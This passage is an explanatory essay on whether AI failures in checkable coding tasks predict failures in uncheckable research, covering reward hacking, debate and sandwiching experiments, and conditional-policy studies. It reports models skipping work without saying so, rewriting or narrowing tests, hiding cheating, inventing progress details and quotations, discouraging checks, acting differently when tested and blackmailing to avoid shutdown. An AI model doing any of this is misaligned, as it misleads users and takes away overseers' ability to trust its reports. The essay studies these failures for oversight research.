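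A surrogate can mislead even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate on average, a better surrogate improves the outcome on average, and the treatment still does harm overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug improves a blood marker in 80 of 100 patients and worsens it by the same amount in the other 20. The change lowers the risk of death by one percentage point for each of the 80 and raises it by ten points for each of the 20, who are more sensitive to the marker. The drug improves the average marker reading, but it prevents 0.8 deaths and causes 2, a net increase of 1.2 deaths per 100 patients. *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015) notes that Prentice's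 criterion and several later ones do not exclude this possibility.

Researchers can test a surrogate directly only with data that include the true outcome. Medicine often has such data, because earlier trials followed patients until enough of them had died or recovered. These data give doctors some basis for using the surrogate in a new trial of a similar treatment, but a new drug may have effects that the earlier ones did not. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 reporting guideline, calls Prentice's criteria for validating a surrogate conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

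### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists have no prospect of checking one of the best-known predictions about black holes as directly as doctors can eventually count deaths. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit radiation. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the radiation's temperature would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than the background radiation that fills the universe. The calculation also applies known physics at extremely short wavelengths, where that physics may not hold.

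But physicists can build systems that obey similar equations. Where a fluid flows faster than sound, sound waves cannot travel back upstream, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. Theory predicts that these "dumb holes" emit an acoustic equivalent of Hawking radiation, and Jeff Steinhauer reported observing it in an ultracold gas in 2016.

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argued in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2017) that such experiments can support the claim that real black holes radiate. Similar equations alone would be weak grounds, since the equations might be wrong for black holes. They therefore relied on universality arguments, which are theoretical reasons to think the effect does not depend on what the medium is made of at the smallest scale. If so, it doesn't matter that a fluid is made of atoms and a black hole is not. In *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*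 (2016), Thébault put the case in terms of external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the experiment that produced it.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) replied in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that this argument assumes what it needs to show. The laboratory result is evidence about black holes only if the universality arguments apply to black holes, and an experiment on a fluid cannot establish that they do.

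The idea's defenders gave it a probabilistic form in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016). A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that microscopic details make no difference in fluids. An experiment detects the acoustic radiation with probability 0.9 if they make no difference and 0.5 if they do. Suppose also that black holes radiate with probability 0.9 if both microscopic details make no difference in fluids and black holes resemble fluids in this respect, and with probability 0.4 otherwise. The fluid experiments do not affect the probability of that resemblance.

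| Probability that black holes resemble fluids in this respect | Probability that black holes radiate, before the experiment | After one positive result | After enough results to be certain about fluids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.450 |

The experiment provides some support in both rows, so Dardashti and his co-authors are right that confirmation is possible. But someone who doubts the resemblance should barely change their mind, however many fluids physicists test. The probability of the resemblance limits how much support all the experiments together can provide, and evidence for the resemblance has to come from elsewhere.

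Later work has narrowed the disagreement. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) examines a calculation by Unruh and Schützhold that is central to the case for universality. The calculation depends on three assumptions, and it would support the robustness of Hawking radiation only if there were evidence that all three hold for black holes. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) still maintains that laboratory evidence can support the existence of Hawking radiation in space, given plausible universality arguments, but accepts that future experiments on other kinds of system might fail to produce the effect. Both positions make the inference conditional on universality. They still disagree about whether theoretical plausibility is enough to establish universality for an object that nobody can test.

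### Conditions for extrapolating from AI experiments

These debates suggest several conditions for applying a result from a checkable task to an uncheckable one. Researchers should start with a proposed cause that they can divide into stages. For example, an agent that overclaims might find an unfavourable result, recognise it as unfavourable, and leave it out of its report. Researchers can then see at which stages coding and research might differ, for instance because a coding agent expects someone to run the tests. The failure should also arise in the experiment the same way it would in ordinary use. A model deliberately trained to overclaim may do so for a different reason from one that picked up the habit in normal training, just as an artificially induced disease may differ from the natural one.

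Researchers should then observe at least one late stage in the uncheckable task. Unlike officials planning to distribute bed nets, AI developers can run the agent on the target task and record what it does. Even if they cannot tell whether its conclusion is true, they can check whether its report omits an unfavourable result that appears in the records. These records serve the same purpose as the human cells in the aflatoxin research.

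They also need to look for other routes to the same failure. An agent might report a false conclusion because it misunderstood the statistics, and its records would then show no omitted result. Other routes matter even more when a laboratory tests a remedy. If training reduces test tampering, the drop in tampering is a surrogate for honesty in research reports, but the training might affect those reports in some other way. A surrogate that was reliable for one training method may not be reliable for another.

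Finally, evidence that the tasks are alike must come from outside the checkable task where researchers first saw the failure. Repeating a coding experiment can make its result more certain, but it cannot show that research tasks work the same way. Tasks with delayed or withheld answers can provide some of this evidence, as completed trials do for surrogate endpoints. But they cannot by themselves show that an agent behaves the same way when no answer will ever arrive.

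## Do failures in both kinds of task have the same cause?

One cause that could operate in both checkable and uncheckable tasks is the way developers grade models during reinforcement learning. An editor of the forum LessWrong set out the argument when recommending Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, and noted its similarity to Paul Christiano's earlier essay *What Failure Looks Like*. It has four steps:

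1. Training can favour one output over another only if the grader can tell them apart.
2. On tasks that are hard to check, the grader can't tell work that is successful from work that only looks successful, so both earn the same reward.
3. Looking successful is usually cheaper than being successful, so training tends to produce models that aim to look successful.
4. On tasks that are easy to check, the way to look successful is to succeed. The same models therefore do well on these tasks and much worse on the others.

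### A small model of grading

The first two steps hold because a reward depends only on what the grader sees:

R(y) = r(g(y))

Here y is the model's output, g(y) is what the grader sees of it, and r is the reward the grader gives g(y). If g(y₁) = g(y₂), the two outputs get the same reward, however much they differ in quality.

The third step depends on costs and on how often the model could succeed honestly. Suppose apparent success earns a reward of 1 and an admitted failure earns nothing. An honest attempt succeeds with probability s and has an extra cost c, for instance because the grader penalises long answers. A faked success earns the reward unless the grader detects it, which happens with probability d. Honest work then earns s − c on average and faking earns 1 − d, so training favours honest work only if:

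d > 1 − s + c

Let c be 0.05. If the model can solve a coding task 90% of the time, honesty is the better strategy once the grader catches more than 15% of fakes. If it can solve a research task 30% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 75%. Harder tasks therefore need better graders, but uncheckable tasks tend to have worse ones. Developers could lower the threshold by rewarding honest reports of failure. A reward of 0.5 would lower it to 40% for the research task, but a model that gave up immediately could also collect that reward.

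When two strategies earn the same reward, the outcome may depend on the model's existing habits. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) analyses an idealised model that mixes several fixed strategies, with training adjusting how often it uses each. Strategies that earn less than the best reward gradually disappear. Among those that tie for the best, whichever was more common at the start increases its lead as long as some worse strategy remains. A model that began with mostly honest habits might therefore keep them under a blind grader, provided that honesty took no extra effort. Much of the argument depends on the claim that faking takes less effort.

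Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that the two kinds of task share an incentive, not that their failures come from a shared tendency inside the model. Training might still produce a separate habit for each kind of task whose grader has a gap. Fixing the coding grader would then leave the research habit unchanged.

### What Greenblatt saw

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on tasks of both kinds. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It implemented none of the interruptions and ran no tests. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. The model described its work as an "additive approach"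 that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

Greenblatt saw something similar in research. He gave Opus 4.5 a small project that involved reproducing a published result about language models, and it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. These parts were usually difficult, easy to get wrong and hard to test automatically. He tentatively guesses that training had rewarded leaving out work that might visibly fail. This is what the small model of grading would predict for tasks with a low chance of honest success.

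Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished less often. Greenblatt attributes this mostly to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, and less to an improvement in the underlying tendency. He also saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had begun giving models harder tasks at about the same time. In one project, several agents worked separately to raise a score, and he asked another agent to merge their approaches. That agent did not clearly tell him that one approach was cheating, though it said so immediately when he asked.

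AI reviewers caught many of these problems but not all. Some accepted misleading write-ups even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact type of cheating involved. Their ratings could also be a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs in which the AI cheated accomplished less but looked better. Since developers also use models as graders, this gives some support to the argument's second step.

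Greenblatt suspects that something like motivated reasoning plays a part in what he calls "apparent-success-seeking". He doesn't use the term to mean a single coherent goal or deliberate sabotage, and he calls some of this account guesswork. He often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities, which he thinks makes the failures more common and more visible than in ordinary use. His cases are good evidence that overclaiming happens in both coding and research, but weaker evidence that it has one cause, because he didn't vary the checking while keeping the task the same.

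Greenblatt also reports that models seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual work and writing. He expects this problem to have partly separate causes. Grading could still be responsible, since a grader that notices almost nothing would reward whatever plausible answer took the least effort. But the cause could also be a lack of training on such tasks, in which case a model might put in little effort without having learned to look successful. If so, coding failures would be weakest as evidence about the tasks that developers have the most trouble checking.

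### Forecasts and later evidence

In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both estimates were approximate, and applied to tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But he thought similar failures would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, automatic tests don't help, and judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. If both forecasts come true, developers will have fixed the failure in one kind of task without fixing it in the other. That would be evidence against a single general disposition causing both failures, but not against a shared incentive causing them.

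The year ends in April 2027, and evidence from the months after the Redwood Research post is mixed. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 a few days after the post, and one user commented there that the model was better at finishing whole tasks. The same user had already heard from a supplier of training environments that Anthropic had introduced rules against some of these behaviours. This suggests that targeted training can reduce the failures people notice.

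The safety report that Anthropic published with Opus 4.7 also described incidents involving another model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one, a user asked why a subtask was taking so long. Mythos Preview had never started it, but invented technical details about its progress and discouraged the user from checking. In another, a tool returned nothing and the model wrote a report with made-up quotations from named colleagues. The LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* includes a comparison by Opus 4.7 that matches most of the incidents to Greenblatt's categories and rates several as closer to direct lies than anything Greenblatt had seen. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the incidents serious alignment failures, but not signs of a universal goal.

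Anthropic drew the incidents from several versions of Mythos Preview, not necessarily the final one. It also selected bad cases, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. To compare models on a related problem, Anthropic re-created a cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, and found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at concerning rates. But taking forbidden actions to complete a task is different from overstating what one has done, so this comparison provides little evidence about Greenblatt's main forecast.

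### Lack of ability

A model may fail at both kinds of task because it isn't good enough at them. Greenblatt's follow-up questions help test this explanation. He asked an agent to build a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, but the agent included the result of an intermediate step in the question. When he asked to see some data, it showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately.

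The agent was therefore able to recognise the flaw, but it may have noticed it only when the question prompted it to look. Greenblatt also found that models sometimes take a request to look for problems as a hint that one exists. Asking the same question about sound work would show how often the agent reports flaws that don't exist, and so how far its admissions can be trusted.

This method doesn't work for the hardest uncheckable tasks, because nobody knows which flaws the model should have found. Wei Dai, commenting on the Redwood Research post, suggested that inability might be a more serious danger than lack of effort on such tasks. People can notice a lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks, but a model that tries hard and can't reliably solve difficult alignment problems might produce solutions that convince both people and itself.

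### Random error

Failures may also have no consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. Incoherence ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its errors are entirely inconsistent.

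The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and safety questions. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among runs on the same question, longer runs were more incoherent, although their average accuracy was similar, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but these results were noisy.

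If most failures are of this kind, a mistake in a coding task is weak evidence of which mistake a model will make in research. Developers could also reduce such errors by combining several attempts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

But failures that are incoherent on this measure can still have a stable cause, such as a tendency to look successful. Suppose an agent fakes success in 30% of runs and is honest in the rest. If an honest run scores 1 and a faked one 0, the average is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Incoherence is therefore 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7, which makes the failure look mostly random even though every faked run made the agent look successful.

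The results also don't carry over easily to uncheckable tasks. Measuring bias requires a right answer, so Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined targets. They believe the training objectives for these tasks matched what developers wanted. Where objectives are poorly specified, they worry that the mismatch would come to cause most errors as more capable models made fewer errors of other kinds. Objectives for uncheckable tasks are hard to specify, so systematic error could make up a larger share of the failures on them.

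Researchers can measure variance without knowing the right answer. Hägele and colleagues did this for open-ended safety questions by converting the answers to numerical vectors and measuring how far apart the vectors were. Disagreement between runs shows that at least some answers are unreliable, but every run can also give the same wrong answer.

### Behaviour that depends on the type of task

A model could also have a stable tendency that appears only in certain tasks. For example, it might work carefully when it recognises signs of a test and carelessly otherwise. It would earn high rewards in training on checkable tasks, but we could learn nothing from its record on those tasks about how it behaves elsewhere.

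Barzdukas and colleagues showed that such a model is possible by building one. They put "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice questions, then trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on an equal mixture of two patterns of behaviour, which they call conditional policies. In one, the model introduced itself as Alice, answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. In the other, it introduced itself as Bob and did the reverse. After training, it used each name about half the time.

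The researchers next trained the model with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Afterward, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Its accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to 0, although they were the same questions with a different label. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. Training had changed which pattern the model followed without removing its ability to answer.

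The result held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also held when the researchers replaced the labels with two sets of questions, one on reading comprehension and one on science. In another experiment, they labelled questions with years and trained the model first on those labelled 2025 and then on those labelled 2026. Each round improved its answers for that year, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at 0. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks would fix each failure only after it had appeared.

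These experiments show that better performance on one set of tasks need not improve performance on another, even when both require the same abilities. Constructed examples are enough to show this, but they don't show how often ordinary training has the same result, because the researchers put the two patterns into the model themselves. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately simple and artificial.

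Real models show some signs of narrower splits. Greenblatt wrote in reply to comments on his post that learned behaviours had turned out more specific to their context than he had expected at this level of ability. In the same discussion, the head of a company that sells AI security scanning wrote that much of the company's work seems to consist of making tasks resemble training tasks and convincing the model that the company can check everything it does. These are impressions rather than experiments, but they suggest that a model's behaviour may depend on whether it expects to be checked.

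### Failures that need a checker

Some failures, such as rewriting a test, can occur only when a checker exists. Other failures, such as overclaiming, need only a report and someone to read it.

| Failure in a coding task | Does it need a checker? | Possible counterpart in uncheckable research |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a test so that it passes | Yes | None that is direct |
| Writing only narrow tests that are sure to pass | The agent creates its own | Choosing an experiment that is unlikely to contradict the conclusion |
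| Skipping a difficult part without saying so | No | The same failure |
| Reporting success after seeing an error | No | The same failure |

Greenblatt saw a version of the second failure, though he is less confident about it. The models tended to avoid testing whether a whole program worked and instead ran small tests that were likely to pass. He guesses that training had penalised visible test failures. An agent that designs its own research experiments can likewise choose ones that are likely to succeed.

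A failure that depends on a checker, such as editing tests, is harder to extrapolate because its counterpart in another task may look different or may not exist. Researchers would learn nothing from finding no edited tests in a thousand research reports, because reports have no tests to edit. Overclaiming in a coding task is more useful evidence because researchers can look for the same behaviour in research reports. Even if they find it in both, the causes might differ, since a model could have learned to overclaim separately in each task.

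The distinction is also not absolute, because most uncheckable work has a judge, and a model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses much as it exploits a test's. A separate question, which experiments can address directly, is whether a model that learns to cheat on tests becomes more likely to overclaim elsewhere.

### Leike's case for optimism

Leike, who works at Anthropic, gave a more hopeful account in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly during 2025, and Opus 4.5 was the best aligned of those he compared. Simple changes to training had large effects. For example, after Anthropic added training data meant to reduce misbehaviour by agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down,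 the measured rate of such misbehaviour fell to almost zero and stayed there.

Opus 4.5 is also one of the two models Greenblatt found misaligned. Both assessments could be right, because a judge can easily recognise blackmail in a transcript but would find it much harder to notice that a long research project had skipped its hardest part. An AI company employee who replied to Greenblatt argued that current models lack several worse faults people had feared, such as persistently seeking power or strategically undermining oversight. The employee accepted that overclaiming was more common than they had thought.

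Leike says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though much of its research in 2025 focused on supervising them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they had correct labels for don't benefit from extra reasoning, so their methods had little to improve. He doesn't think this necessarily prevents models from automating alignment research, because researchers can measure progress in several areas and decisions that rely on research taste take up only a small part of researchers' time. Models could also make up for poor taste by trying many ideas. Researchers would then keep the interesting findings and have the models replicate them.

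But choosing which findings to keep requires judgement, and replication removes only errors that vary between attempts. One reader also doubted that performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure Leike relies on, captures the hard part of the problem. PGR compares a strong model trained by a weak supervisor with one trained on correct answers. Researchers need correct answers to calculate it, so they can't measure it directly on an uncheckable task.

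Jacob Pfau objected more broadly in the comments that human science corrects many of its errors because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by copies of one model would lack this protection. He added that reviewers can't isolate the fuzzy parts and check only those, because even checkable work involves judgement throughout. Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them correct such errors. He also argued that most of the small judgements don't matter much, but still called improving performance on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points in the plan to automate alignment research.

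## What do experiments with hidden answers show?

Researchers can measure how often a judge is wrong by hiding a known answer and comparing the judge's verdicts with it. Whether the results apply to a task with no known answer depends on why the judge went wrong.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design called sandwiching, which places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. She had in mind models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had absorbed much medical writing but didn't reliably use it to give good advice. For example, people with no medical training might try to get good advice from the model without consulting doctors or medical books, and doctors would then score the result.

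The untrained people stand in for future overseers of a model that knows more than anyone, and the doctors know the hidden answer. If the untrained people get advice as good as the doctors could have got, that is some evidence that their method would also work when nobody is better informed. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts must contribute nothing to the training, because otherwise the experiment would test the experts' supervision rather than a substitute for it.

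Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first, simplified test of the idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an Anthropic assistant that was far weaker than current models. One task used high-school to professional-level exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other used QuALITY questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit per question so that nobody could read the whole story. The study used existing answer keys instead of experts.

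| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of participants with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants did better with the model than either did alone, but they became overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. Without an answer key, nobody would have known which of the confident answers were wrong.

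The experiment was also easier than the situation it modelled. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Every question had one unambiguous answer, and the model had probably learned from similar questions, which are common on the web. The researchers also excluded one participant from each task who had beaten the model's best score without help. This kept the judges weaker than the model, as sandwiching requires, but made it harder to observe cases where the assistant was no help.

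### Training a model to satisfy a hurried judge

Nobody had trained that assistant to win the approval of the participants judging it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of training that does reward approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to score highly with it.

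For the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, a separate model wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges with an average of 34 tests each. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

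Wen and colleagues then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
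|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved accuracy, but it made the wrong outputs more convincing. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two figures in each row come from the same questions.

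The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before, but the errors were harder to see. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more persuasive. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of APPS tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem had passed 58%, but its error was much easier to find.

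When Wen and colleagues used the same kind of training but rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The similar results in reading and programming support the idea that a shared incentive can produce the same failure in different tasks. They don't show that a single disposition inside a model causes the failure in both tasks, because the researchers trained a different model on each one.

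### A dispute over the reading results

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward model never received the story. The language model received only the beginning of it during training, which in 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. The language model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, so persuasion was almost the only way to earn more reward.

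They first reproduced the original pattern in one of the two reading set-ups, where reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and asked for reasoning before the answer. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Another run by Chandna and colleagues casts doubt on their claim that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove the reward hacking.

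The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain a model on the programming task. They found milder faults in that task. Training had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They say in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

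In a reply included in that version, the original researchers say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people with no time to check a long text, and that they consider shortened inputs common in practice. They also point out that nothing in the training explicitly rewarded deceiving people. A commenter objected that the original paper had described its set-up as standard practice, and that later papers had cited it as an example of misalignment arising naturally.

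The reading results are now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They are better evidence about a narrower case, in which the model usually can't find the right answer and the grader can't tell whether it has. Some uncheckable research may be like this. A simple comparison of drawbacks and rewards also predicts that faking will be worthwhile in such cases. The criticism affects the programming result less, so that result is stronger evidence.

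Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write such code when given a particular cue. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats a result like this as a failure to transfer between tasks, which leaves open whether the model internally represents its work as wrong. The model may also have had no such representation. Either way, a detector that works on a failure researchers induced may miss one that arises unintentionally.

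### Changing what the judge lacks

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were short of time. In other experiments, the judge lacks something else, such as a text or the ability to follow an argument, and this changes the conclusions. Many of these experiments test debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer while the judge questions it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

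In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a QuALITY story but hid it from the judges. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model, which could not see the story either, found most convincing. With AI judges, this selection made verdicts more accurate in debates, where an opponent could reply, but less accurate in consultancies, where one model argued alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which many of the human judges' errors in consultancies arose because the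 consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent that has read the same story can quote that evidence.

Debate's advantage is less reliable when the judge has all the information but reasons less well than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two handicaps across nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Debate helped on these, though less than letting the judge read the article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. One likely reason is that debaters can quote a missing passage to a judge more easily than they can give the judge the skill to follow a proof.

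Kenton and colleagues also let models choose which side to argue. A lone consultant persuaded the judge just as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Training on those verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones slightly less often.

Later studies have looked at what determines whether debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used code and logic problems with no hidden information, where one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. This setup beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, judges did much less checking once a critic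 had spoken. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the models work through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average but slightly lowered stronger judges' accuracy.

Human judges may also start with mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In experiments with 507 people, they arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

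Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy appeared to fall from 85% to 79%. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read one debate did better on a related question about the same subject. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the change was not statistically significant. There is therefore little evidence that the correction carried over, even to a related question whose answer the researchers knew.

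These differences affect which experiment best represents an uncheckable task. A reviewer who has no time to read the records of forty experiments is like a judge who can't see the text. A reviewer who reads all the records but can't follow the statistics is more like Kenton and colleagues' weaker judges. Khan and colleagues' results are encouraging about the first reviewer but provide little evidence about the second.

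Most of these experiments also leave out training. A model that learns from thousands of verdicts may find weaknesses in the judge that never appear in a single debate. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They cite another in which training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

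### When there is no answer to hide

A judge who hasn't been given a known answer may make different mistakes from one facing a question nobody can answer. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator had rated as unambiguous and had answered correctly when given enough time. Each story contained evidence that could settle the question, which may be why debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. There may be no such evidence in a dispute over whether an honesty test measures honesty.

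The kinds of error may also differ. More time should help a judge who is wrong because of a three-minute limit, but it would not necessarily correct a shared assumption like the nineteenth-century belief in the aether. Experiments that handicap people are well suited to producing errors of haste or ignorance, but not errors that the best experts share.

Cotra proposes looking for methods that work in many subjects and for people at several levels of ability. If the same method keeps helping people match those who know more, she sees no particular reason for it to stop working when the model moves from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them. This inference is reasonable for a small step, but it depends on the method succeeding consistently. Kenton and colleagues found that a method can help with one handicap and do little for another.

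A hidden-answer experiment can still provide a warning even if it differs from the uncheckable task in some ways. If competent people accept polished errors in short programs, it would be rash to assume they will catch polished errors in research.

Researchers who built an experiment on the party game Codenames set a more demanding standard for claims that a method will generalize. They want anyone making such a claim to explain how the method compensates for a particular weakness in the overseer, and to argue that the same mechanism would work in the target task. Their example is an overseer who must judge a draft law by reading it carefully, predicting its effects and deciding whether those effects meet the law's goals. If AI assistance took over the reading and the prediction, success would depend on how often the overseer errs in the final decision, so an experiment would need to reproduce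 errors of that kind.

In their version of the game, a language model gives a one-word clue meant to point to several "good" words while avoiding "bad" ones. A simple program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it reaches a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed. Another program acts as the overseer, and the researchers can give it a specific flaw:

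- **A lazy overseer** doesn't look through all the good words. Making the clue-giver list the words it is aiming for fixes this.
- **A negligent overseer** overlooks some of the bad words. Adding a critic that points out dangerous bad words fixes this.
- **A biased overseer** misjudges how similar words are. Neither remedy fixes this.

These results follow from how the researchers wrote the programs, so they are not discoveries about language models, but they illustrate the kind of argument needed to support a claim that a result generalizes. Suppose a reviewer accepts a research report because it omits an unfavourable experiment that the reviewer had no time to find. This is like negligence, and a critic could point out the omission. If the reviewer instead wrongly believes that the experiments measure honesty, the problem is closer to bias, and success with the negligent overseer is no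 reason to expect the critic to help.

The Codenames researchers also made the test harder by rewarding the model for fooling the overseer:

R = Rₒ + α(Rₒ − Rᵣ)

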